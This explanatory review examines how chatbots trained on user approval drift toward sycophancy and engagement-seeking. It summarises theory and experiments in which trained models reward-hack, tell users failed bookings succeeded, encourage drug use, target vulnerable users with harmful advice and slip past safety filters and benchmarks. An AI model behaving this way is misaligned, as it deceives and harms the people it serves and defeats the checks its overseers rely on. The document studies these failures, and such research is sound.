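# How adaptive AI systems drift toward engagement-seeking after release, and why risk assessment before release misses it

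## How AI systems change after release, and what engagement-seeking means

Many AI systems keep changing after release, and some of the changes result from how users react. In an invented example, people turn to a chatbot when they are upset. One user writes that her friends have all turned against her. The chatbot warmly takes her side, and she presses the thumbs-up button. Another user with the same complaint gets a reply suggesting that his friends may simply be busy, and he closes the app. The company trains the next version on many such reactions, then does the same again some months later. Each version challenges distressed users a little less than the last, although nobody at the company chose this and a reviewer would probably find any single reply kind. Real companies do train AI systems on user ratings, but it takes evidence to show how far the rest of the example follows from that.

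Engagement is how much, how often and how long people use a system. Companies measure it in messages, session length or return visits. Engagement-seeking behaviour means outputs that raise use or approval without a matching benefit to the user, whether or not anyone intended it. One form is sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating users in ways that sacrifice accuracy or the users' own interests. Drift is a gradual change in a system's behaviour after release. The term is ambiguous because the change may be in the model itself, its stored notes about a user, or only the conversation.

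### Locked models and the update cycle

A language model turns text into a reply using its weights, a very large set of numbers adjusted during training. In most deployed chatbots, the weights do not change while people use them. Telling a model mid-chat that it did well has no effect on them, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual process as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. "Learning from users" therefore usually means that the company repeatedly gathers conversations and ratings, trains a new version, tests it and swaps it in.

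In *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026) at the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, distinguish three kinds of model. A locked model does not change with use and gives the same result whenever it gets the same input. A continually learning model updates with every new sample or task, while an adaptive model changes in distinct versions. A chatbot does not strictly meet the definition of locked, because it picks its words partly at random and can answer the same input differently, but its weights are locked between updates. In the broadest sense, an adaptive system is any whose behaviour toward users changes after release because of data from its use. A chatbot whose weights are locked between updates can therefore still be an adaptive system over the course of a year.

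The standard way to turn people's reactions into new weights is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare or rate several answers to the same prompt, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements so that it can score answers no person has read. The language model then answers many prompts, the reward model gives each answer a score, called the reward signal, and training shifts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Paid contractors often supply the judgements, ranking tens of thousands of responses per system. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, give the cost of that labour as a reason to use signals from ordinary users instead. These include thumbs-up ratings, choices between two answers, and continued use. Developers usually combine user feedback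 with other signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and agreement with the company's written rules alongside whether users like the answer, and says that the relative weighting of these signals shapes the resulting model.

### The routes of change

Retraining on user feedback changes the model's weights for everyone who gets the new version. OpenAI improves ChatGPT by training it further on people's conversations unless they opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*, and excludes business customers' data by default. People who have opted out can still send OpenAI ratings. When a user rates a reply from Anthropic's chatbot Claude, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on the feedback.

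Companies update their AI models at very different rates after release. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, in about a year. Cursor, which makes programming tools, updates its coding model much more often. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a loop that collects users' responses to the model, converts them into rewards, retrains the model, tests it and releases new weights as often as every five hours.

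The company is best placed to notice such a change because it has both versions and can give each the same prompts, but explaining a difference is harder. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) uses the term "update opacity" for cases where even experts cannot tell, on inspection, why a new version answers an input differently from the old one. *Update Opacity* (2026) treats this as a governance problem too, because someone has to decide which changes to disclose, when, and to whom. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which followed 18 people in the United States who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, notes that users typically have no say in updates and no record of what changed.

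Companies also choose between versions of a model based partly on how much people use them. In an A/B test, the company gives a new version to randomly chosen users, keeps the others on the old one, and compares the two groups. This also changes the model's weights, but by selection. A version that nobody trained for engagement can still win because people used it more, and the next round of work may start from that version. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) documents 15 generations of social chat models for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, with releases from July 2024 to April 2025. Seven of eight newly deployed models raised engagement in seven-day A/B tests, with gains of up to 8.8% in breadth (roughly, how many people chat) and 19.4% in depth (how much each of them does). Over the same project, the rate at which the models followed instructions rose from 59.2% to 84.8%, so some of the extra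 use may reflect a better product. Users in such a test see only one version, so they can't compare the two. The company sees only what it chose to measure, and a week is too short to detect a harm that takes two months to develop.

Stored memory adapts a system to one person at a time without changing its weights. The system keeps notes about the user in separate storage and adds relevant ones to later conversations. ChatGPT's memory began in 2024 with notes that it wrote mostly on request. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, from June 2026, describes a background process that goes through past chats and updates the notes, so that a planned trip to Singapore becomes a trip the user has taken. What the system retains from past chats can therefore change from one conversation to the next, as OpenAI's *How does Reference saved memories work* also tells users. Users have a fair chance of noticing such changes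 because they can read and correct a summary, but an evaluator who opens a fresh account is unlikely to see them because its memory is empty. OpenAI graded the new system on carrying facts forward, following preferences and staying current. A chatbot could do well on all three while avoiding disagreement with a particular user who dislikes being contradicted.

Hatherley and Sparrow (2023), in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, distinguish change over time from differences between copies in use at the same moment. They were writing about hospitals, where each hospital's copy of a program might learn from its own patients and slowly diverge from the others. Memory produces similar differences from a single set of weights, so two people who ask ChatGPT the same question on the same afternoon may get answers that differ in substance.

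An AI system's behavior can change fastest within a single conversation. A language model produces each reply from the text so far, including its own earlier replies, so an hour of reassurance becomes part of the input for whatever comes next. The model's behavior can shift within an evening without any change to its weights or memory, and the shift goes away when the user opens a new chat, unless memory carries it over. The user sees the whole shift, but in small steps. In the diaries that Vecchione and colleagues collected, sessions ran from fifteen minutes to four hours. A test made of single questions and answers doesn't reproduce the state a model reaches in a long conversation.

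A model can also stay exactly as it was while its users change, so that the maker's tests no longer cover how people use it. In May 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year before. Most of the people in the study by Vecchione and colleagues first came to a chatbot for schoolwork, planning or information, and moved on to relationships and distress without deciding to. "I don't think I actually realized it was happening," one of them recalled. Burgon and colleagues note a similar problem in medical software, where locked models can lose performance as the clinical setting around them changes.

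### Engagement that serves treatment and engagement that replaces it

Clinicians also want engagement, because a treatment can do little for a patient who stops attending or never practises the skills it teaches. But clinical care deliberately leaves time between sessions, which Vecchione and colleagues say lets patients absorb what they heard and develop coping skills on their own. They also say that a good therapist questions one-sided accounts instead of endorsing them. Usage logs don't record any of this, so someone who opens an app each evening to practise a breathing exercise counts as a returning user, just like someone who asks it each evening whether her partner is secretly angry.

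One participant in that study said that a chatbot's continual questions "really made me spiral worse", and that a later talk with a human therapist settled the matter. Others had no therapist. One had given up therapy because of the cost, and several valued having something that answered at once and did not judge them. The same amount of chatbot use may therefore displace care for one person and be the only support another can get. The study cannot establish how common either experience is, because it had eighteen participants, all of whom already relied on chatbots.

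*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports an experiment that separates engagement from benefit more clearly. In it, 1,161 American adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. People who got a neutral farewell wrote an average of 0.23 more messages, while those who got "before you go, I want to say one more thing" wrote 3.60. Four other manipulative replies, including a plea not to leave and a pretend grab at the person's arm, also kept people longer. Curiosity and anger explained the effect, but enjoyment did not. The researchers then read 250 of the conversations in which people had kept writing, and in about three quarters of them the person said again that they wanted to go. A company counting messages would have recorded these conversations as engagement. The participants were paid strangers in a single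 scripted session, so the result covers only the minutes after a goodbye and doesn't show whether such replies lead to lasting reliance.

### Designed and learned engagement

Sometimes engagement is the stated goal. Irvine and colleagues built a reward model for Chai, a companion app. In the basic version, the training label marked a reply as engaging if the user wrote back and as unengaging if the conversation stopped there, even if the reply had persuaded the user to go to bed. The chatbot drafted several replies at each turn, and the app showed the one with the highest score. The chatbot's own weights did not change. In A/B tests, the method lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised user retention by more than 30%.

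Other habits emerge in training without anyone intending them. The reward for Cursor's coding model depended partly on the edits it made, and Jackson and colleagues report that the model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Engineers noticed through monitoring that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward. The habit came from penalty avoidance and had nothing to do with keeping people chatting, but it shows that training can produce behavior that looks like conscientious help in each individual reply.

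Many cases fall between the two, because people chose the target but training produced the behaviour. Designed and learned behaviour are hard to tell apart from outside. When De Freitas and colleagues said goodbye 1,000 times to chatbots on five companion apps, they coded 37.4% of the replies as manipulative; 200 goodbyes to Flourish, an app built for wellness, produced none. They read the contrast as a sign that design intent matters. That is plausible, but the replies alone cannot show whether somebody instructed the model to keep users from leaving, or whether it learned to do so from fiction or from training on retention. Vecchione and colleagues similarly distinguish warm, human-like cues, which companies choose, from sycophancy, which may emerge from training, and they hold companies answerable for both because both are foreseeable. The difference matters to anyone assessing a product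 because a designed feature usually leaves a written record, while a learned one may be visible only in what the system does.

### Two clinical settings

Regulators authorise a medical device after reviewing it for a stated purpose. *Co-Lifecycle Governance for Learning Medical AI* points out that regulators built their systems for products whose performance stays fixed. Locked models fit such rules, and in 2023 Hatherley and Sparrow wrote that approvals of medical AI had so far gone only to locked systems. They also thought patients might benefit from adaptive systems. For example, a wearable monitor that warns of low blood sugar could keep adjusting to its wearer's body.

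People also use general-purpose chatbots for mental health support, although their makers did not build them as treatment. Vecchione and colleagues invited users of both purpose-built and general-purpose chatbots to take part in their study, but every participant was using the general-purpose kind. No regulator has authorised general-purpose chatbots for this use, so the companies decide how a chatbot should treat a person in distress and what to test. In May 2025 OpenAI wrote that it checked its models' answers on subjects such as suicide and health before a launch, but that it had not had a similar check for sycophancy and was adding one.

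In either setting, the maker can carry out a pre-deployment risk assessment, which identifies and estimates possible harms before release. The first step is hazard identification, which means listing the ways the product could hurt someone. Examples include a wrong dose from a program that suggests insulin doses, or instructions for self-harm from a chatbot. The maker then estimates how likely and how serious each harm is and adds protections. The risk that remains is called residual risk, and a maker that releases the product is judging that risk acceptable. Hazard identification is difficult for the chatbot that challenges distressed users a little less with each version, because the hazard is a trend across versions and doesn't appear in any single reply. If the maker doesn't list this hazard, nobody estimates it, and it is left out of the residual risk.

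## Theory: why learning from user approval can favour engagement over benefit

If a chatbot is rewarded for its users' approval, any behaviour that increases approval raises the reward, whether or not it benefits the users. Theorists have tried to work out when influencing users becomes the easiest way to gain approval, and how strongly training then favours that influence.

### Approval as a stand-in for benefit

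Developers cannot directly observe whether a conversation helped someone, so they reward something they can observe, such as a thumbs-up. Researchers call this substitute a proxy reward. A proxy may track the real goal well until a system is trained heavily on it and learns to raise the proxy without advancing the goal, a pattern known as Goodhart's law.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, explain how this happens with advice. The value of advice depends on what happens after the user acts on it, but a user who rates it at the end of the chat can only predict that, and the chat has influenced the prediction. A system can therefore get a higher rating either by giving better advice or by making the user more optimistic about poor advice. The researchers trained small open models as shop assistants for simulated customers, who could not see the product data and had to ask about it.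 Each customer's outcome was scored −1 for a purchase that lacked the feature they needed, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, depending on the price. As models trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while the average outcome score fell below zero, so customers would on average have done better to buy nothing. One trained model claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. The customers were also language models, so the experiment doesn't show how often real shoppers would be misled.

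Users also rate replies before many harms appear. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer on any one evening, but repeated for weeks it can delay an honest look at the situation, and ratings of single replies don't capture that harm. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) similarly criticises standard training from human feedback for assuming that people can judge a reply on the spot. *CharacterFlywheel* found that the timing of ratings matters too, because users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question and rewarded the concrete answer that followed. A reward model trained on thumbs therefore favoured long answers over questions.

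Continued use can mislead developers as well. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and wonders whether to refill it. In their model, a user has an impulsive side, which goes straight on to the next item if the last one appealed to it, and a reflective side, which decides only when the impulse is absent. If the impulse takes over after a share p of items, a user who has already had enough will still consume p/(1−p) more on average. That is one extra item when p is 0.5 and nine when p is 0.9. Even a platform run purely for its users' welfare can go wrong in this model. Sessions grow longer both when the content stays worthwhile for longer and when it becomes more compulsive, and developers can't tell which has happened from session lengths alone. The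 model describes feeds of posts and videos, so it applies to chatbots only to the extent that people answer the next message on impulse.

### When a system changes the people it learns from

People's tastes and beliefs also shift in response to what a system shows them. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change that a system's own behaviour causes in its inputs. A news recommender scored on predicting clicks can improve its score by predicting better or by making its readers more predictable. It might make them more predictable by strengthening one interest in each reader, or by driving away readers whose tastes are hard to guess. Such shifts can also be good. For example, a collision alarm that works changes its own data by preventing crashes.

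Whether a system exploits this depends on how it learns. Krueger and colleagues say an incentive is present if shifting the users would raise the score. They call the incentive hidden if the learning method cannot detect this, for example because it uses only the immediate result of each action, and revealed otherwise. A system may therefore behave well only because its learning method hides the incentive, and a seemingly harmless change of method can reveal it.

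They tested this with a game in which a program plays against its own previous move. A program that cooperates loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round, so one trained only on immediate reward should never cooperate. With the basic training method, programs almost never did. The researchers then added population-based training, in which many programs learn in parallel and copies of the best regularly replace the worst. Programs in large populations often cooperated, although the reward had not changed. A different learning method led to lasting cooperation in three of five runs even without population-based training. In a toy news recommender, adding population-based training made predictions more accurate and also changed readers' interests faster and further. Moving the programs between separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier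 influence, largely solved the problem in the simple tests but did not work well in the recommender.

Choosing between chatbot versions by A/B test resembles that outer layer. Developers may train each version on single replies, but the tests in *CharacterFlywheel* compared versions over seven days of use. Selection could then favour a version whose influence on users improves its test results only after several days. Krueger and colleagues did not study A/B tests, so this is an inference from their result.

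### Rewards that depend on the user's state of mind

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models a user whose cognitive state, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, can change. Each state has its own reward function, whereas standard reinforcement learning scores every action with one fixed reward function. The system's actions can move the user from one state to another, and the same action can be good according to one state's reward function and bad according to another's.

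In their example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him one anyway, he rates it −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one +100. After three, his ratings total +100. If training adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, over at least three steps, the best strategy is to convert him.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for a simple class of cases. The user has two possible states, the system can move the user from the first to the second but not back, and nothing happens by chance. Every optimal strategy influences the user if the system can earn a higher average reward after the move than the best average it can earn without it, and if it is trained to maximise reward over a long enough period. The theorem applies to rewards that users give in their current state of mind, as they roughly do with clicks and continued use.

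Shortening the system's time horizon does not reliably solve the problem. Clickbait attracts clicks but erodes readers' trust over time. A system that counts only the next click will keep serving it, while one that looks further ahead can take that loss of trust into account. A chatbot trained on ratings of single replies also has a short horizon, and flattery could be rewarded in the same way. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of time horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

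### How training amplifies a preference for agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when reinforcement learning from human feedback makes a model more sycophantic. Developers usually train the model to maximise reward while penalising it for moving far from the original model. In the ideal case, the result is a simple reweighting of the original model's replies:

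new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and exp is the exponential function. A smaller β means stronger training. (The paper uses β for the reciprocal of this quantity.)

The first theorem follows from this formula and holds for training of any strength. A behaviour becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated, among the original model's replies, with the weight exp(reward/β). The second theorem covers gentle training, where a positive correlation with the reward itself is enough. If a prompt contains a false belief, gentle training therefore makes agreement more common when agreeing replies score higher on average than correcting ones. Under strong training, comparing averages can give the wrong prediction, because the exponential magnifies extreme scores. A few correcting replies with very high rewards can outweigh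 many agreeing replies with moderate ones, or the other way round. The third theorem is a similar result for systems that draft several replies and show the one with the highest score, as Chai's did.

The fourth theorem shows that the learned reward favours agreement on average exactly when the log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing reply to a correcting one, averaged over all pairings, are positive. It assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can represent the raters' preferences exactly. Agreeing replies can win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward. For example, if 95% of them beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 5% are so bad that they lose 9,999 times in 10,000, agreeing replies win 57% of comparisons but have a lower average reward than corrections. The fifth theorem extends the result to a reward model that fits imperfectly, provided that the raters'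 bias is large enough compared with the model's average error and that no preference is close to unanimous.

The sixth theorem describes a remedy. Developers can subtract a penalty from the reward of replies that agree with a false belief, just large enough to keep agreement at its original rate. This changes the trained model less than any other way of preventing an increase in agreement. It requires a reliable detector of agreement, and training may favour replies that the detector misclassifies.

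Shapira and colleagues also checked how often real reward models favour agreement. They used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of a set of prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. The agreeing replies had a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. As the theory predicts, choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made sycophancy more common on those prompts and rarer on the rest. Some of the difference in scores may come from style, because the researchers used different instructions to produce the two sets of replies.

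Their data came from ordinary reward models. They conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, since that person may share the mistake. If they are right, thumbs-up ratings from users are a riskier training signal than paid contractors' judgements.

### A worked example with two groups

An invented example shows how training can affect a small group of users. In it, 90% of users approve of candid replies 70% of the time and validating replies 60% of the time. The other 10% approve of candid replies 30% of the time and validating replies 90% of the time. A chatbot that is always candid gets an average approval of 0.66, and one that always validates gets 0.63. Approval is highest, at 0.72, when the chatbot is candid with the first group and validating with the second.

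The table shows how often a chatbot validates after each round of training, calculated from the formula with each approval rate as the reward and β = 0.2. The chatbot starts by validating 10% of the time with everyone. The calculation assumes that each new version is the starting point for the next and that users' tastes stay the same.

| | Large group | Small group | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
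| Start | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| After one round | 6% | 69% | 12.6% |
| After two rounds | 4% | 98% | 13.3% |
| After three rounds | 2% | 99.9% | 12.2% |

After one round, the chatbot validates the small group about 69% of the time, but the average across all users has barely changed. With further rounds, the average falls back towards its starting value of 10%, because nearly all the validation now goes to the small group, which happens to make up 10% of users.

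The result depends on the chatbot telling the groups apart, from stored memory or from how people write. If it had to treat everyone alike, the rewards would be 0.66 for candour and 0.63 for validation, and one round of training would reduce validation from 10% to about 8.7%. Personalisation therefore makes this harm possible even when most users reward candour.

### What the argument depends on

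First, some users must give feedback that a system can game. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists several reasons why they might. People like validation, they rate replies before the consequences appear, and they can't see everything a chatbot does, such as a failed attempt to book a ticket. The group can be small, and went as low as 2% of users in the paper's simulations. People who expect flattery have some protection. In the model in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), users who correctly judge an AI's average sycophancy can discount its advice, so that sycophancy does not distort their choices on average. Users who underestimate it stay closer to their original opinions than they should. Even users who discount flattery may still enjoy it and press the thumbs-up button.

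Training can also reinforce a behaviour only if the model produces it during training. The formula multiplies existing probabilities, so a reply with zero probability stays at zero. Williams and colleagues note that feedback gaming is not inevitable even when every user is gameable, because a safety-trained model rarely produces harmful replies for users to reward. But rarity may only delay the problem. If the chatbot in the example validated the small group once in 10,000 replies at the start, the rate would be 0.2% after one round, 4% after two and 45% after three. Real training uses a limited sample of replies, so it could miss such a rare one.

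Finally, the other training signals must be too weak to cancel the effect. Developers can penalise validation, but a penalty set to correct the average rate can be too small for the people most affected. In the example, subtracting about 0.076 from the reward of every validating reply would return the overall rate after one round to 10%. The small group would still get validation about 60% of the time, and keeping their rate at 10% would require a penalty of 0.6.

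Developers can also limit how much user feedback counts. The *CharacterFlywheel* team judged its models of user signals too easy to exploit to be used directly in reinforcement learning, and used them only as extra scores when ranking candidate replies. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) instead uses a reward that favours honesty. It adapts Bayesian truth serum, a method that scores each answer against other answers to the same question and against predictions of those answers. The paper proves that, under its assumptions and with enough answers, honest answers earn more on average than ones that repeat the user's view, but it does not prove that training would settle on honesty.

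Removing approval from the reward may not prevent sycophancy either. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) models a company that wants its AI to look reliable to users who are unsure how reliable it is. If users mainly check answers that surprise them, answers close to their existing views get checked less. This selective checking alone makes the AI sycophantic when the company advertises high enough precision.

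### Rewarding long-run well-being instead

Instead of user approval, developers could reward how users fare later. Anderson and colleagues propose that providers offer at least one optional mode trained and evaluated for long-term well-being. Users who agreed could answer follow-up questions days or weeks later, some from established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. For training, the signals needing the fewest resources would be features of single replies that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty. A model that predicts from part of a conversation how things will turn out would need more resources. Comparing whole conversations by their later results, such as how much people regretted a decision, would need the most.

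Delayed results are hard to learn from. If someone feels better in March, the cause could be any of several hundred replies, a new job or the spring weather. Companies face this problem even when their only goal is return visits. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that return visits were too sparse, too delayed and too hard to attribute to any one recommendation. It proposes instead rewarding behaviour within a session that correlates with later return. Using signals from single replies in place of well-being would create the same kind of proxy, and training could improve those signals without improving well-being.

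Critics also object that long-term measurement is noisy and intrusive, and that training for well-being imposes the developers' values on users. Anderson and colleagues answer that participation should be optional, that developers should collect little data, and that users should be able to overrule the chatbot. They add that engagement targets already affect people's lives in the long run, and that no one audits these effects.

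Liang and colleagues tried to avoid the wait by simulating the outcome. The simulated customer learned whether the purchase met its needs before rating the shop assistant. With this change, the true score rose during training and ended above zero. Their analysis suggests that the simulation need not be perfectly accurate, as long as the assistant's reply cannot influence the outcome the simulation predicts. But predicting how months of reassurance will affect someone's friendships is much harder than predicting the result of a purchase, which is simple and easy to check.

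Even accurate long-term ratings can reward the wrong kind of influence. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat better. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to change her diet. Alice would end up truly satisfied and would say so in a questionnaire months later, though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she first asked for help.

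Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each either permits undesirable influence or can be too cautious to be useful. For example, using only the user's initial preferences could lead a therapy chatbot to keep encouraging unhealthy thoughts that the user endorsed at the start but would later have questioned. The strictest rule allows influence only if the user would prefer the result to having no system, whatever state of mind they judged it from. In Bob's case, only doing nothing satisfies this rule. But a therapy chatbot is meant to change how people think and feel, so its developers have to decide which changes count as improvement.

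## Training experiments: what models learn from user feedback

In 2024, Williams and colleagues tested whether training on user approval can make a safety-trained language model harmful. Experiments from late 2026 show which parts of the set-up their result depends on.

### The training loop

The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that behaved well in nearly all of their test conversations. It talked with simulated users, played by other language models, in four kinds of conversation:

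- **Therapy talk:** a user describes a temptation, such as going back to a drug, and wants encouragement.
- **Booking:** the chatbot tries to book a flight, a table or a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see.
- **Action advice:** a user is unsure whether to do something risky, such as skipping medication.
- **Politics:** a user asks a leading question about a disputed subject.

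Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 128,000 different openings. None appeared twice in a run, so the chatbot could not succeed by memorising them.

In each round of training, the chatbot held thousands of conversations, and a language model rated its replies from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers gave a thumbs up to the top sixteenth of the conversations and a thumbs down to the bottom sixteenth, and ignored the rest. They then updated the chatbot with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes replies with a thumbs up more likely and replies with a thumbs down less likely. KTO needs only ratings of single replies, which a thumbs button supplies, and not comparisons between replies. The researchers repeated the process with the updated chatbot until the ratings stopped rising. They then examined the version with the highest ratings, because a company would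 probably release that one.

### What the chatbot learned

In the first experiments every user was "gameable", meaning harmful behaviour could win their positive feedback. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training continued. A chef who had once overdosed asked whether to take heroin before a food critic's visit, and the trained chatbot called it a great idea. A transplant patient asked about skipping a dose of the drug that prevents organ rejection, and the chatbot suggested taking a break from it. In the booking conversations, the chatbot often claimed a failed booking had gone through. Sometimes it questioned the user's plans instead, or carried on as if no error had occurred.

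The same thing happened with Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. A different training method, which only imitates the best conversations, gave similar results more slowly. The speed of the change surprised the researchers, because the original model rarely produced harmful replies for training to reinforce. They suggest that KTO picks up small differences among mostly harmless replies and pushes the model further toward the ones users prefer.

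### Targeting a small minority

Few people who seek help with an addiction would reward a chatbot for encouraging it, so the researchers repeated the therapy conversations with a mixed population in which most users preferred constructive replies. The chatbot also saw notes about each user, similar to those a memory feature keeps. The notes described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

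Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to give them harmful replies while treating the others appropriately. In one example, the researchers showed a trained chatbot two versions of a man who had lost his temper at work and at home, identical except for the character notes. It praised the "independent" man for recognising the harm he was causing and offered to explore the reasons, but told the "gullible" one that his staff and family were to blame and that he should assert his dominance.

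The percentage of users who were gameable made almost no difference to how much harm those users received. The team's summary, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs*, argues that the absolute number of conversations with gameable users probably matters more, because a model needs only enough examples to learn from. If so, a company with millions of users could have this problem even if very few of them reward harmful replies.

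The cue could also be arbitrary. In follow-up tests where half the users were gameable, Williams and colleagues replaced the character notes with hints about a favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The chatbot learned to target the "red" users even faster. In another test the openings were identical, so the chatbot had to work out a user's type during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with the others.

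Asking a trained chatbot to reason in writing before it replied almost never stopped the harm. In its reasoning, the chatbot usually justified the harmful advice as good for the user. According to the notes in one extreme test, thousands of doctors were certain the user would die from taking methamphetamine, yet only one of 20 replies advised against it. Searching the written reasoning for openly bad intentions would therefore have missed most cases.

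Standard tests missed the problem too. The table gives the scores Williams and colleagues report on two sycophancy benchmarks and one toxicity benchmark. Higher scores are worse. The first sycophancy benchmark measures how far a user's hints sway a model's quiz answers, and the second how far a user's remarks about a piece of work sway the model's feedback on it.

| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
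|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk with added safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Action advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored slightly better than the original on the benchmark questions. These questions contain no sign that the user is gameable, so nothing in them would trigger a change in the chatbot's behaviour. In the discussion below the team's summary, one of the researchers guessed that adding the character notes to the questions would make the scores much worse.

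### Two remedies that could backfire

The researchers first tried mixing ordinary safety training into every round, using two public datasets of preferred and rejected answers, which made up as much as 75% of the training data. This reduced harm only slightly in some kinds of conversation. In therapy conversations the chatbot stayed harmful, yet it scored better than the original model on all three benchmarks. A developer who relied on those benchmarks would have concluded that the safety training had worked.

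The second remedy was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, filter out harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried filtering with a general instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point harm scale, and one variant also used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking conversations, it stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. The chatbot instead learned to talk people out of booking, for example by suggesting to someone interested in a film festival that reading so many subtitles might be tiring. Users might never notice this steering, although they would eventually discover a false booking.

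In the booking and action-advice conversations, the filter missed subtle manipulation even though it had access to the booking errors and instructions to look for hidden ones. In the therapy and political conversations, it removed most of the plainly harmful examples, but the chatbot still became harmful. The team's summary suggests that the chatbot extrapolated. If users consistently prefer the slightly worse of two acceptable replies, training may push a model past the worst example in its training data. Checking each example for harm would not prevent that.

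### What the simulation leaves out

The researchers instructed the gameable users to like harmful replies, so the experiment shows what training can do with such feedback but not how many real people give it. Some details were also artificial, since the booking tool always failed and users who took a risky action always enjoyed it at first. The researchers did not test real users, because repeated deployment would have been expensive and possibly unethical.

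The conversations had only one or two exchanges. In exploratory runs with up to ten steps, training became unstable and produced no clear increase in harm. The researchers blame their training method and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods improve, but the experiment offers no evidence for that. The models were also small, and except in the tests of remedies, approval was the only training signal, whereas companies usually combine several.

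### When the chatbot can't tell users apart

The 2024 result depends partly on whether a chatbot can recognise the users who reward harmful replies. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) hid from the chatbot which users these were. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, to offer empathy to simulated users, and rewarded it according to how each user felt at the end. In the standard set of users for this kind of training, 24.6% privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. The researchers varied that share from 0 to 50%.

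They tested the results on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. Readers had blamed half of the posters. Judge models then checked whether each reply cleared the poster without naming anything the poster did wrong.

The original model cleared 34% of the people at fault, and training without validation-seekers barely changed that rate. The rate rose with each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers, by about 3 points according to one judge model and 4 according to another. The trained model still distinguished people at fault from those who weren't as well as before, but it was more likely to clear both groups. Asking for honesty hardly helped. The rate rose by 11 points for people at fault who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong, and by 13 points for those who didn't ask.

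Targeting returned when the researchers told the model each user's goal during training. At least 96% of the time, the model then told people who wanted validation that they were not at fault, whether or not they were, and it became stricter with the others. Both studies found that a minority's feedback can distort training, but which users get the distorted replies depends on what information the model has about them. In the 2024 test with identical openings, targeting was only partial, because the chatbot identified users imperfectly and some harm reached the wrong group. A memory feature makes users easier to identify, so it could make targeting more likely.

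In the earlier example with two invented groups, a chatbot that had to treat everyone alike became more candid because most users rewarded candour. That did not happen in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. They report that their model seldom challenged anyone during training, so users who might have welcomed a challenge had few chances to reward one. A majority that values honesty may therefore offer little protection if the model rarely tries being honest.

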